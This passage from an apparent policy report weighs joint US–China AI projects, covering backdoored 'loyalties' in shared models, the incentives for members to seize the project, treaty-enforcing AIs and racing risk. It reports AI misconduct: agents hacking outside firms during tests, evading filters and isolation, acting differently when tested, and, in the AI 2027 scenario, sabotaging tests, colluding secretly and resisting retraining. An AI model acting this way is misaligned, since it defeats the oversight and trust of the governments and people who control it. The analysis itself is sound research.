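Researchers have built simple versions of such models to see whether anyone could detect or remove the hidden behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The standard safety training of the time did not reliably remove this behaviour. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only ask the model questions, failed. A state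 would presumably take more trouble to hide an aim than these researchers did.

These results suggest that each member should be able to inspect the training data and weights for itself, before a model is used and before it helps train the next one. That is awkward for a project designed to keep any one member from possessing the weights. Inspectors would have to work inside the project's secure machines, probably with their own AI tools, and the other members would have to make sure those tools did not copy or alter the weights. Someone would still have to check the inspectors, as the antennas in Iraq showed.

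Giving each government its own copy, as Goldstein and Salib propose, would not remove the danger. A loyalty hidden in the shared base model might survive each side's fine-tuning, as the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived safety training. A government could then be running its ministries and armed forces on a system that secretly served its rival.

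## Would shared control still bind members once the systems became far more capable?

A state would gain little by secretly making a joint model loyal to itself if the model were only a good office assistant, but a great deal if it could run an army. Other ways of cheating would also bring larger gains as the model became more capable. An agreement that suits every member at the start can therefore fail later, even if no member has changed its aims.

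### When a member would stay

Suppose a joint project is worth V and a member's share of it is s. The member could try to take sole control. If the attempt worked, which has probability q, the member would have the whole project, and if it failed, the member would have none of it. Either way it would lose L, through reprisals, lost trade and a damaged reputation. Staying is worth sV and trying to seize the project is worth qV − L, so the member stays while

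s ≥ q − L/V

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. With s = 0.5, q = 0.8 and L = 40, the right-hand side is 0.4 when the project is worth 100, so the member stays. When the project is worth 1,000, the right-hand side is 0.76, so the member seizes the project. The member switches from staying to seizing at a value of about 133.

| Value of the project (V) | Staying | Seizing, if the loss is always 40 | Seizing, if the loss is 40 per cent of V |
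|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| 200 | 100 | 120 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 760 | 400 |

A larger fixed penalty only postpones the switch. If the loss were 400 instead of 40, the member would stay until the project was worth about 1,333. A project whose value doubled every year would grow tenfold in a little over three years, and one that doubled every month would do so in a little over three months. Shared control lasts only if a seizure is unlikely to work or if the loss grows with the project. With q below 0.5, this member would stay at any value, even without a penalty. With q at 0.8, its loss would have to stay at least 30 per cent of V.

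Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, reaches a similar result about people and AI systems. The model measures the harm the weaker side can do as a fraction of what the stronger side can produce, so the same harm matters less as the stronger side's output grows. The weaker side keeps its leverage only if it can still do relatively large harm or if the stronger side still needs something from it. Mohseni assumes, but does not derive from the model, that both kinds of leverage fade as AI improves. States may also keep some leverage over each other that people would lose over AI, such as nuclear weapons.

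The size of a member's share also affects whether it is tempted to seize the project. If two members have equal shares, neither is tempted until its chance of success is above 50%, but with ten equal members, each could be tempted by a chance slightly above 10% once the project was valuable enough. Each new member therefore has to make a seizure harder, to offset the smaller shares. Forethought's Intelsat plan gives just over half of the equity to the United States, the member best placed to take over, which makes the project more stable on this calculation.

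Members may also fear each other. Suppose each believes there is a one in five chance that its partner will seize the project first. Staying is then worth 0.4V instead of 0.5V. A member with a 45 per cent chance of seizing the project successfully would stay at any value of V if it trusted its partner, but if it didn't, it would try to move first once V grew large enough. Neither government needs to want this outcome for its own sake, as in the war condition at the start of the report.

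Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, models a consortium of AI developers and finds that cooperation lasts only if the future loss from punishment is at least as large as the immediate gain from cheating. Members would pool their model weights, and a cheat would automatically lose access to the pool within 72 hours of a confirmed violation. Because the pool keeps improving, the loss from exclusion would grow with the project, as the condition requires. But the cheat would keep the weights it already had, and would lose much less if it could improve them alone. Young's condition also treats the gain from cheating as constant, so it leaves out the growth in that gain that makes the problem hard.

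### Testing the safeguards

Votes alone do not change how likely a seizure is or how much the state responsible would lose by it. They may do so indirectly if officials or engineers refuse an order that plainly breaks a treaty, but a government would need fewer of those people once models did more of the work.

Split keys lower q, the chance that a seizure works. The mathematics behind a threshold key stays as strong when the model becomes more valuable, but the machines around the key are a weak point. A member would not spend $10 billion on finding a flaw in the project's secure chips if the model were worth $1 billion, but it might if the model were worth $1 trillion. A highly capable AI could also help it search. q is therefore likely to rise with the value of the project, and the calculation above, which keeps q at 0.8, may overestimate how long a member would stay.

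Spreading the data centres across countries reduces what a host could gain by seizing those on its territory. If half of the project's compute were abroad, where the partners could switch it off, a host that took over its own half might gain only half of V. With q at 0.8, the attempt would be worth 0.4V, less than the 0.5V from staying, so the host would stay even without a penalty. This works only while the project's compute is a large part of what the host could use. A host with many more chips at home could move the weights onto them, and if the system could speed up chip production, the original division would matter less each year.

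Patell and Guest consider a similar arrangement for a country acting alone. The United States could keep a large number of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise of restraint, that country could seize or destroy them. The stake could grow over time as the American economy grew, which would meet the requirement for a loss that rises with the gains. They see three difficulties:

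- If the United States ever gets the chips back, it can wait until then and break its promise afterwards.
- A stake large enough to deter an aggressive government may be too large for any government to accept.
- A country strong enough to overpower its rivals might also be strong enough to take the chips back by force.

The host country could make it hard for the United States to recover its stake by destroying the chips as soon as it noticed an attack. The United States would therefore have to strike its rival and the host at the same time. Data centres on partners' territory could serve a joint project in the same way, as long as the partners could disable them within minutes.

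Money that members have already spent is much weaker protection. Patell and Guest point out that an aggressive state has more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding an early war, so it would willingly pay the same amount to join, then wait. A $100 billion contribution at the founding would therefore be weak evidence of what the contributor would do once the system could win wars.

If every member had its own copy of the model, as in Goldstein and Salib's plan, a member that took over the joint laboratory would gain only future improvements to the model. Its partners could also defend themselves with their own copies, which would become more useful as the model became more capable. But members could easily leave, since each would already have most of what it needed to continue alone.

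National fallback programmes have a similar effect, because a seizure is worth less if a partner can soon resume its own research. But the partner's programme would have to stay close behind the joint one. A six-month lag might be tolerable while models improved slowly, but disastrous if six months of research produced a system that could disable the partner's defences. A fallback programme also makes the other members suspect that its owner is preparing to leave.

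Reputational damage is probably the form of retaliation that would weaken first. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the country seemed to benefit. Other governments normally punish a broken promise in their later dealings with the state that broke it, but a dominant state might no longer need those dealings. Katzke and Futerman go further and argue that no realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when survival is at stake.

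That is too strong if the retaliation threatens survival. A nuclear attack would be an enormous loss at any value of V, and Fearon's doubts about whether AI can remove nuclear deterrence apply here too. But the host would be seizing a building on its own territory, and few leaders would threaten nuclear war over that. They might do so later if the host used the system to threaten their country's existence, but by then the host might be better able to defend itself. Partners could instead threaten to destroy the seized data centres, which would take away the prize, but they would have to act before the host copied the model elsewhere.

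### Leaving, or asking for better terms

Without seizing anything, a member could withdraw its staff and use what they had learned to train its own model. Suppose e is the part of the project's value that it could rebuild alone. Leaving requires no force and the treaty may allow it, so the penalty would probably be small. In that case, the member would stay only while s was at least about e.

Know-how raises e for every member, but members need compute to use it. On Abecassis and colleagues' figures, the United States has about five times as much compute as China, so in a project with equal shares it could reach the point where it did better alone while China still needed the partnership. A project could lower e by staying ahead of anything a single member could build, or by leaving more of the research to locked models so that staff learned less they could take home. Staff would then also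 be less able to see what the project was doing.

A member that could leave might instead stay and demand a larger share. Suppose two states could each earn 40 alone and 100 together. If they share the gain from cooperating equally, each receives 50. To join, one of them closes its national programme and sends its researchers and data to the other. Some years later, the host could earn 80 alone and its partner only 5. Cooperating now adds only 15 to what they could earn separately, and if they share that equally, the host receives 87.5 and the partner 12.5. The partner still prefers this to leaving and earning 5, although it would have had 40 if it had never joined.

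Mohseni's paper relies on the same distinction. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if talks failed, which can be less than it had before the two sides met. For the weaker member, a project that never breaks up could be nearly as bad as a seizure. This is the best reason for a member to keep a fallback programme despite the suspicion it causes.

### The first AGI project as a world government

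In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Hadshar argue that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. Someone has to decide what the AI will aim for and whose word is final when its instructions are unclear, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, the project might be able to automate almost the whole economy, build its own army, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from catching up, in which case it would hand power back only if it chose to.

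MacAskill and Hadshar call the details speculative. The outcome depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and how little the project relies on outsiders. If they are right, the founding rules of a joint project would become something like a constitution, and shared control would matter more as the systems improved. They would like several democratic governments to run the project, with a fixed share of the votes for each country. They think one vote per person would be dangerous, because a country might increase its population very quickly by creating digital citizens. They accept that fixed shares could become badly out of proportion as populations changed.

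Their case for several governments includes a deliberately simple model in which any democratic leader has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy. The risk is 20 per cent if one leader controls the project, but 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent, if four leaders would have to cooperate to do it.

The reply is that a board governs the project only while it controls the machines. In the model, the risk depends on how many governments it would take to misuse the system, not how many have votes. If the host could take over the data centres by itself, that number would fall to one and the risk would return to 20 per cent. American custody of the NATO missiles was "essentially symbolic" where the host's troops controlled the site. The kill switches and divided weights in Forethought's Intelsat plan are meant to keep the number of governments needed above one. Four leaders might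 also all want to misuse the system for the same reason, such as fear of an outside enemy, and multiplying their separate chances would then understate the risk.

Pooling resources could also make a takeover worse. MacAskill and Hadshar note that other countries might keep a single government from dominating them by obtaining its model's weights, either by threatening war or by withholding parts needed to make chips. These tactics are less likely to work against a consortium that includes the whole chip supply chain and has more military power. A host that seized such a project and kept what its partners had contributed would therefore face weaker outside opposition than if it had built AGI alone.

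Both sides of this argument assume a large and rapid jump in capability. MacAskill and Hadshar also consider it possible that AI will improve gradually and competitors will keep up. In that case, a joint project would be more like Intelsat. The project's members could renegotiate as their positions changed, and none would have much reason to seize it.

### An AI that enforces the agreement

Most of these safeguards weaken as the system improves. The rivals could design an AI whose main purpose is to enforce their treaty, so that the safeguard improves along with the system. The best-known version of this idea is in *AI 2027*, a forecast written as fiction by the AI Futures Project.

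In the story, American and Chinese diplomats consider merging their AI research into one international project. They do nothing, because neither government wants to appear to give in and neither believes technical checks can guarantee the other's honesty. Several months later, each side has a superhuman AI that negotiates for it. The two AIs design a third, Consensus-1, which puts the treaty above any later order and resists retraining. Factories then make chips that can run only this AI. Both countries replace their old chips at the same pace, so that neither can gain by backing out halfway.

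The two countries do not have to find every old chip, because once most of the chips on both sides run the treaty's AI, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to defeat that AI on its own chips. This lowers q in the staying condition, and would keep lowering it as the project became more valuable, because the treaty's AI could be as capable as the systems it policed.

The danger would be greatest during the changeover to the new chips, when a government that thought it was about to lose its lead for ever would have a strong reason to cheat. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a later scenario written with help from the same group, estimates that it would take nearly a year to make enough of these chips. For the first few months in the scenario, governments shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI compute and cut the fast connections between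 the remaining chips so that nobody can train a new model. They then bring the data centres back gradually, with devices on the servers that let auditors check for training. Intelligence agencies try to keep hidden compute below 5 per cent. The enforcer may also come late, since in *AI 2027* it appears only after both countries have superhuman systems and the United States has five times as much compute as China.

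In *AI 2027*, an AI called Consensus-1 enforces the treaty between the United States and China, but nobody can verify it on behalf of both governments. American officials suspect that China's own AI is only pretending to be loyal, and they offer to prove it if they can examine the weights. China suspects a trick and refuses. Instead, it uses older models to run American tests on its own computers. Its AI passes, perhaps because the AI had sabotaged the tests. A month later, China's AI secretly offers the American AI a deal at China's expense. The published treaty is a decoy, and Consensus-1 also enforces a secret bargain between the two AIs. By 2030 the AIs have organised the overthrow of the Chinese government.

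The scenario shows only what its writers find plausible, and they present it as a forecast, not a recommendation. But a government that cannot check its own AI has good reason to reject a treaty written by that AI. Letting rival AIs test each other may not help. In the later scenario, a disloyal AI alters its own records and casts doubt on the honest AI, and human scientists cannot tell which to believe.

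Patell and Guest identify problems that would remain even if the designers were honest. Inspectors would have to show that known systems obeyed the treaty and that no powerful system existed in secret. Someone with the weights can cheaply retrain a model to drop its restraints, which is why the chips in *AI 2027* run only the agreed model. The enforcer would also have to stop permitted systems from helping to build successors without the same limits, and from inventing ordinary-looking technology that a member could later turn into a weapon. An AI that ignored later orders would be very hard to correct if its designers made a mistake, and it could lock in bad principles as firmly as good ones.

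A narrower enforcer, able only to read reports from chips and switch off those that broke the rules, might be easier to trust. Because it would not need to be very capable, all members could have its weights and training data and test it as often as they liked. But it would be less able to resist a member's most advanced AI, which would bring back some of the weakness Consensus-1 was meant to remove.

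### Decisions that take longer than events

Safeguards also need time to work. *AI 2027* uses a progress multiplier to measure how much AI systems speed up research on AI methods. With a multiplier of 10, a week's work produces as much progress as ten weeks would without AI. In the story, the multiplier for the leading American system reaches 200 in February 2028. The table applies the multiplier to three delays from other proposals and from Intelsat's rules.

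| Delay | Ordinary research time that passes at 10 times the speed | At 200 times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours, before Young's consortium excludes a cheat | 1 month | About 20 months |
| 60 days, before Intelsat's lower voting margin applied | About 20 months | About 33 years |
| Three months, before Aarne and Petrie's rules expire | 2.5 years | 50 years |

The largest figures are unrealistic. *AI 2027* itself assumes that research would run into diminishing returns and physical limits, and the multiplier does not cover the time needed to build chips or weapons. Even so, if members took two months to agree on a response to one model, the laboratory might have moved on to the next.

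Limiting votes to important decisions would not solve this. In the later scenario, American allies vote only on high-stakes matters, including anything that might give the United States a decisive advantage, while Americans decide almost everything else about development. But when AI systems do the research, a decisive advantage could come from thousands of routine decisions that nobody thought to put to a vote. Forethought's draft treaty requires a two-thirds vote to deploy a model and to adopt the project's safety policy, but it does not list starting a training run as a major decision. Using a new model inside the project to speed up research might also not count as deployment.

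Members could instead decide in advance that work stops unless enough of them renew their approval. A host that wanted to continue would then have to persuade its partners before the next step, and slow voting would delay the project rather than put weaker members at a disadvantage. But a few governments could stall the project for unrelated reasons, or outsiders could catch up during a pause.

The timing of the permanent settlement raises the same problem. Forethought's interim terms would end in 2045 or five years after AGI, whichever came first. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all human work more cheaply than people. If there is doubt about when AGI has arrived, a committee of experts would decide. The draft does not specify who would appoint it.

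A system could change the balance of power long before it met that definition. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which an AI surpasses the best human experts at nearly every cognitive task in February 2028, and superintelligence arrives in April. Robots match human dexterity in May, but there are too few of them to do everyone's work. A committee applying the definition strictly might not have started the five-year clock by then. A member that benefited from the interim terms would have reason to dispute the evidence to prolong them.

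MacAskill and Hadshar favour interim terms because people will be better at designing a government for a world with AGI after they have had time to think, and AGI could help them. But the balance of power would be changing during those years, and the member with the most control over the AI might get the best advice from it. The members most at risk would need their keys and off-switches to keep working until a new agreement replaced the old one, even if that took longer than five years.

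Members would do better to renegotiate before the biggest change in power than after it. The treaty could set an earlier and narrower trigger for renegotiation, such as models carrying out a set share of AI research with little human help. Someone independent would have to measure that share, since Anthropic's estimate for its own research relied on its own models. A member could also try to stay just below the treaty's figure. Several triggers, including a fixed date within the next few years, would be harder to avoid than a single vague one.

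## Would a joint project make frontier AI safer or riskier?

A joint project could keep all its members and still build something dangerous. Developers could lose control of the AI, so that it pursued goals they did not intend and they could not stop it. Rival states could go to war. Thieves could steal the model's weights, or users could use the system to cause harm. Whoever ran the system could gain too much power over everyone else.

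Experts disagree widely about loss of control. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 40 per cent thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI posed a large risk to humanity's survival or that it posed none.

The main alternatives to a joint project are a national project run by one government, continued private development under regulation, and a ban on the most advanced systems, verified by inspectors.

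| Arrangement | Loss of control | War | Theft and misuse | Concentrated power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint project of rivals | Less racing, but everyone depends on one project's methods | Less fear of a rival's lead, more danger if the project breaks up | One target, with staff from several states | Several governments, no competing developer |
| Single national project | No race at home, but the race abroad continues | The rival has most to fear | One target under one state's security | One government, no competing developer |
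| Regulated companies | Depends on whether the rules limit speed | The rival still fears the host country's lead | Several targets with uneven security | Several developers that can expose one another |
| Ban with inspection | Low if nobody cheats | Low if both sides trust the inspectors | Mostly existing models | Roughly as now |

### Pressure to cut corners

The main safety argument for a joint project is that racing competitors take fewer precautions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple model of this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

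A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so if e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e more than letting a rival win. But it also adds ε/n to the risk of disaster, because it might have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when

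s = µ / (e × n)

or when s is 1, if the formula gives more than 1. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and five teams choose 0.2. The table uses µ = 1 throughout and gives the chance of disaster for different levels of knowledge.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
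| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that encouraging teams to merge would be the most useful way to reduce their number. They also thought that joint projects could reduce enmity. But a merger helps much more if it ends the race. If the only two teams merge, the remaining team has no reason to take any risk. If two teams out of five merge, four remain, and the chance of disaster in the first column falls only from 80 to 75 per cent. A US–China laboratory would therefore do far more for safety if it also stopped other developers from racing, which Hausenloy and colleagues propose but Goldstein and Salib do not.

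Adding competitors can sometimes lower the risk. When skill matters far more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams skimp on precautions, and a weak team rarely wins in a large field. With µ = 6 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 2 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five. The model assumes that a team taking every precaution runs no risk, so it leaves out the danger that even a careful monopoly could cause a disaster.

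The table suggests that sharing information about capabilities would be a mistake, since teams take more risks when they know how close the race is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a different conclusion because its two firms can change speed at any time, whereas each of Armstrong's teams chooses once. A firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Governments in a joint project would watch each other continuously, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably the better guide for them.

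Fudenberg and Koh also find that rivals may slow down without merging. The firms race when the risk of disaster is low. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leading firm pauses to let safety research catch up. At intermediate risk, either outcome can last, because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh think this might also apply to the United States and China. A joint project or a treaty would be most useful at intermediate risk, where it could persuade each government that the other would hold back.

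### Time to learn

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) estimates how much a race might shorten the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they all followed the rule that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the risk would be about 4 per cent. Gan presents these figures as an illustration, and he took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

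Delay helps in this model because safety research continues while capability research slows. A year of safety research at the assumed rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. If developers learned nothing from safety research, a slower pace would mainly leave dangerous systems in use for longer. The case for using a joint project to gain time therefore depends on whether its members would learn something useful during the delay.

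The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American technology companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects the race to continue. Even if every company used a quarter of its compute for safety, the risk would fall only from 75 to 54 per cent. Limiting one company's speed would also achieve much less than a rule that bound them all.

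In Gan's model, the race also slows to the coordinated pace if every company publishes its findings immediately, because no company can then get ahead and each bears all the danger that its own research adds. Researchers in a joint laboratory who saw all of each other's work would be in a similar position, unless some members kept their best methods for national programmes. But regulated companies would gain the same 51 months from an enforceable speed limit. A joint project could add a way to make rivals in two countries follow one rule.

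### Larger training runs

A joint project could also speed up AI progress. MacAskill's Forethought note describes training runs three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be, which would bring AGI sooner. He would "gladly trade" the lost time for more control, including the ability to stop and start. He thinks a lead big enough to allow pauses of even a few months could be hugely valuable.

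Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how long the project would have to pause. He assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of compute. With three times as much compute from the start, the 18 months would shrink to about twelve and a half, and with ten times as much, to about eight. To know as much about safety as the slower racers did at the end, the project would have to pause for a total of five and a half to ten months. MacAskill's bargain is therefore good only if the members use the lead to wait, and for longer than a single short pause.

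Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that a country that pools its efforts to beat China may find it politically harder to slow down later, even with a larger lead. A project that included China would not have this problem, though its members might still have to worry about developers elsewhere.

### Could one project contain its systems?

An incident in July 2026 showed that money and expertise do not guarantee containment. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

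METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August 2026. OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they mainly wanted to understand how the test scored them.

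On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot, and the company stopped the run, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

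These failures are evidence against relying on one well-funded developer to contain its systems, whether a company, a government or several governments own it. A joint project would hire many of the same engineers and use similar tools. Rendall and colleagues add that frontier systems can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently during them, so a clean test result would reassure members less than they might hope.

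But the same events also count against leaving the work to several companies. If each developer had an independent 10 per cent chance of a serious escape each year, the annual chance of at least one escape would be 27 per cent with three developers and 10 per cent with one. The comparison would be less favourable to a single project if it had the most capable system, because an escape could then do more harm.

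More observers might have caught the July attack sooner. OpenAI's staff had no early warning from Hugging Face's side, and METR investigated only afterwards. Engineers from another member state, with access to the logs and orders to report to their own government, would have had a strong reason to ask what 1,200 agents were saying to each other. They would also know that an escape was an accident. Without Chinese engineers in the project, Beijing might mistake a break-in at a Chinese ministry by an American company's agents for a deliberate attack. The incident channel that the two governments agreed in September could also help prevent that mistake, and it doesn't require a joint laboratory.

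Members of a joint project would also share its mistakes. Under Goldstein and Salib's plan, the American and Chinese versions would come from one base model, so a hidden flaw in it could affect both countries at once. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that researchers had no established methods for modelling how a failure in one widely used AI system would spread. Separate developers would at least make some different mistakes and could learn from each other's.

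MacAskill worries that a bureaucratic project could be incompetent enough to lose control of its AI. Slow decisions would do the most damage during an incident, when members might argue about whose agents were responsible while the agents were still running. A rule that let any site manager stop the system in an emergency, and required a vote only to restart it, would prevent this, but it would also give each host another way to disrupt the project.

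### Theft and war

Merging several developers would give thieves fewer security systems to attack. According to Forethought's study of a single Western project, such a project could also draw on government security and would have more money for protection than any one company. But some weaknesses grow with the number of people and buildings. If three companies with 1,000 employees each merged into a project with 5,000, more people could leak secrets than before.

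A joint project would also be a more valuable target. According to Forethought's study, a single project might provoke more serious and earlier attacks, before its defences were ready. The study concludes that the weights would probably be harder to steal but that thieves would try harder, and it does not settle which effect would be larger. China has more resources than most thieves, so centralising might protect the weights better against criminals and smaller states than against Beijing.

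If the United States and China both belonged to the project, espionage between them would matter less, and theft by outsiders would be the main danger. Khan's case at Urenco showed that one partner's lax checks can let a shared secret reach a third country. But a single project could refuse dangerous requests more consistently than several companies competing for customers.

Katzke and Futerman argue that security creates a further problem for a national project. If rivals can steal its work, they will keep pace and the project will gain little, but if they can't, they may attack it. Very strict security would probably concentrate the work in a few places, making a single military strike more effective. They wrote about an American project aimed at China, but sabotage by an outsider would threaten a joint project in the same way if it had only one site.

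Rendall and colleagues add that a race would encourage states to automate decisions about nuclear weapons, because weaker powers might fear having no time to respond. A joint project could reduce that fear. But slowing down may also be risky. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger comes from a long period in which nobody knows how powerful AI is about to become, and that speeding up could make relations more stable. A joint laboratory might address part of her concern, because its members would see the same results, but states outside it would be uncertain for longer.

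### MacAskill's comparison and the question of power

MacAskill's Forethought note compares an international project with three alternatives. The project he has in mind is a coalition of democracies that includes the United States, not a laboratory run jointly with China.

| Alternative | Advantages of an international project | Drawbacks of an international project |
|---|---|---|
| American government project | Limits the power of any one country and the risk of an AI-enabled dictatorship; more legitimate; more likely to share benefits; perhaps a larger lead, with more time to pause and less pressure to build dangerous military systems | More bureaucracy, which could let competitors overtake it or lead to an AI takeover; more participants, which could weaken security |
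| Regulated private companies | More likely to have a monopoly on AGI, so less racing and more time to deal with risks; perhaps better security through government involvement | More centralised, so power is easier to abuse and innovation may suffer |
| Global project under the United Nations | More feasible; gives less ground to authoritarian governments; less risk of deadlock in the Security Council | Less legitimate; more likely to leave China out, with a risk of a race or a war |

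He tentatively prefers the international project, but he hesitates mainly because this kind of government would be so unusual, might make worse decisions, and would concentrate more power than well-regulated private development.

Forethought's earlier study of whether the West should have one AGI project or several focused on the last of these worries and was less favourable. Forethought's best guess was that centralising would probably be harmful, though it described the question as very unclear.

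Competing companies have commercial reasons to sell their best systems widely, and they employ people who can recognise and expose each other's misconduct. A single project would lose both checks and would work more closely with the government. Its designers could replace these checks with rules, such as letting many companies sell access to its models, but they could also drop those rules later. The study found no plan that looked close to robust enough to stop a centralised project from ignoring its own limits once it had become very powerful.

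Competition between Western companies also has some safety benefits that a merger would lose. Companies scrutinise each other's models, publish safety research to look responsible, and may gain customers if buyers can recognise a safer product. Regulation could restrain the worst of the race. According to the study, China would probably respond to a centralised Western project by speeding up and trying harder to steal the weights, so a merger might end the race between Western companies but intensify the one with China.

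A US–China project should provoke less racing between the two countries. It would also divide authority between two governments, each with experts who could spot a loyalty the other had hidden in the model. But if the project came with a ban on outside training, it would remove independent developers from both countries. If the two governments then agreed to misuse the system, their citizens and everyone else would have no rival laboratory to turn to.

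### A ban with inspection

States could agree not to build the most dangerous systems yet, instead of building them together. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose halting dangerous advances until developers can proceed safely, while people keep using current AI. MIRI's announcement of the proposal suggests monitoring training runs above 10^22 operations and forbidding those above 10^24, the limit Hausenloy and colleagues suggested in 2023. States would gather their AI chips into declared data centres so that inspectors could see how the chips were being used.

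Katzke and Futerman give an example of what inspection would have to achieve. Suppose the United States is close to building a superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it regards as equally bad. A government that cares only about its own survival will go ahead. If inspectors could bring the chance of China building one below 10 per cent, it would wait.

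Some campaigners for a treaty on AI "red lines", limits that no developer may cross, think talk of a "CERN for AI" is a distraction. They want governments to agree on the limits and then create an agency to check compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear plants. They think the main shortage is of enforcement and political will rather than research. They expect politicians to fund a joint laboratory that would become a new competitor a few generations behind the leaders and do little for safety. A joint project that could help would have to absorb all the leading companies during a pause, and they doubt the companies would accept that.

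Political interest seems to favour their approach. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 the heads of several American AI companies supported slowing frontier AI development. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed a letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for a slowdown.

Defenders of a joint laboratory can reply that the two plans need much of the same inspection system. If a project forbids outside training, someone has to count chips and inspect data centres. Creating the inspection agency first would help either plan, and it would let rivals learn to verify each other's claims before they shared anything dangerous. But defenders who argue this concede most of what the campaigners want, since the laboratory would come second. The argument is also weaker for Goldstein and Salib's laboratory, which does not depend on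 a ban and could start without inspectors.

Another objection applies to plans that limit everyone's training but exempt an international laboratory, as MAGIC does. If nobody knows how to build AGI safely, it does not matter who builds it. A limit low enough to be safe will block things governments want to do, so they will ask for exemptions too. If the limit is set just below the dangerous level, crossing it will be as dangerous for the exempt laboratory as for anyone else. Opponents also think the public will accept "too dangerous for anyone" more easily than "too dangerous for you".

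Supporters of an exempt laboratory would say that it matters who builds the system, because a project with no competitors can take precautions that are too slow for developers in a race, such as the safety checks that Hausenloy and colleagues would require before each more capable model. Some safety questions may be answerable only by studying advanced systems, and it would be better to do that in one guarded place. These arguments suggest that an exempt laboratory would be less dangerous than a racing company, but they don't show that it would be safe. After the summer of 2026, its founders would need to demonstrate containment on weaker systems before getting permission to go further.

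A ban also has weaknesses. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit as training methods improved, and Goldstein and Salib doubt that governments would accept a ban at all. If one state cheated successfully, the others might have no comparable system to respond with, whereas members of a joint project would at least know how the best system worked.

### Limiting only the most dangerous abilities

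In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill suggests a compromise in which the international project would have a monopoly only on training runs that were both very large and aimed at the most dangerous abilities. He is most worried about AI that can do machine-learning research or design chips, because it could speed up its own development until people could no longer keep up. He would also include AI that could produce other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens.

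Companies could still train large models for other purposes, though they might need the same permission and oversight as in MacAskill's Intelsat plan. A less restrictive but riskier option would be to forbid large models that were much better at automating AI research, without requiring permits. Because so few companies can afford training runs of this size, inspectors could audit a model at regular intervals during training and even work inside the company. MacAskill compares the rule to laws against financial fraud, which courts enforce even though nobody can list every form of fraud in advance.

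Governments would also pay for abilities that helped people manage the change, through grants, prizes or promises to buy. His examples include AI that forecasts new developments, compares policies, teaches decision-makers quickly or finds treaties that would benefit both sides. Rivals could share these freely. He argues that if China had an AI that was good at finding such treaties, the United States would gain too.

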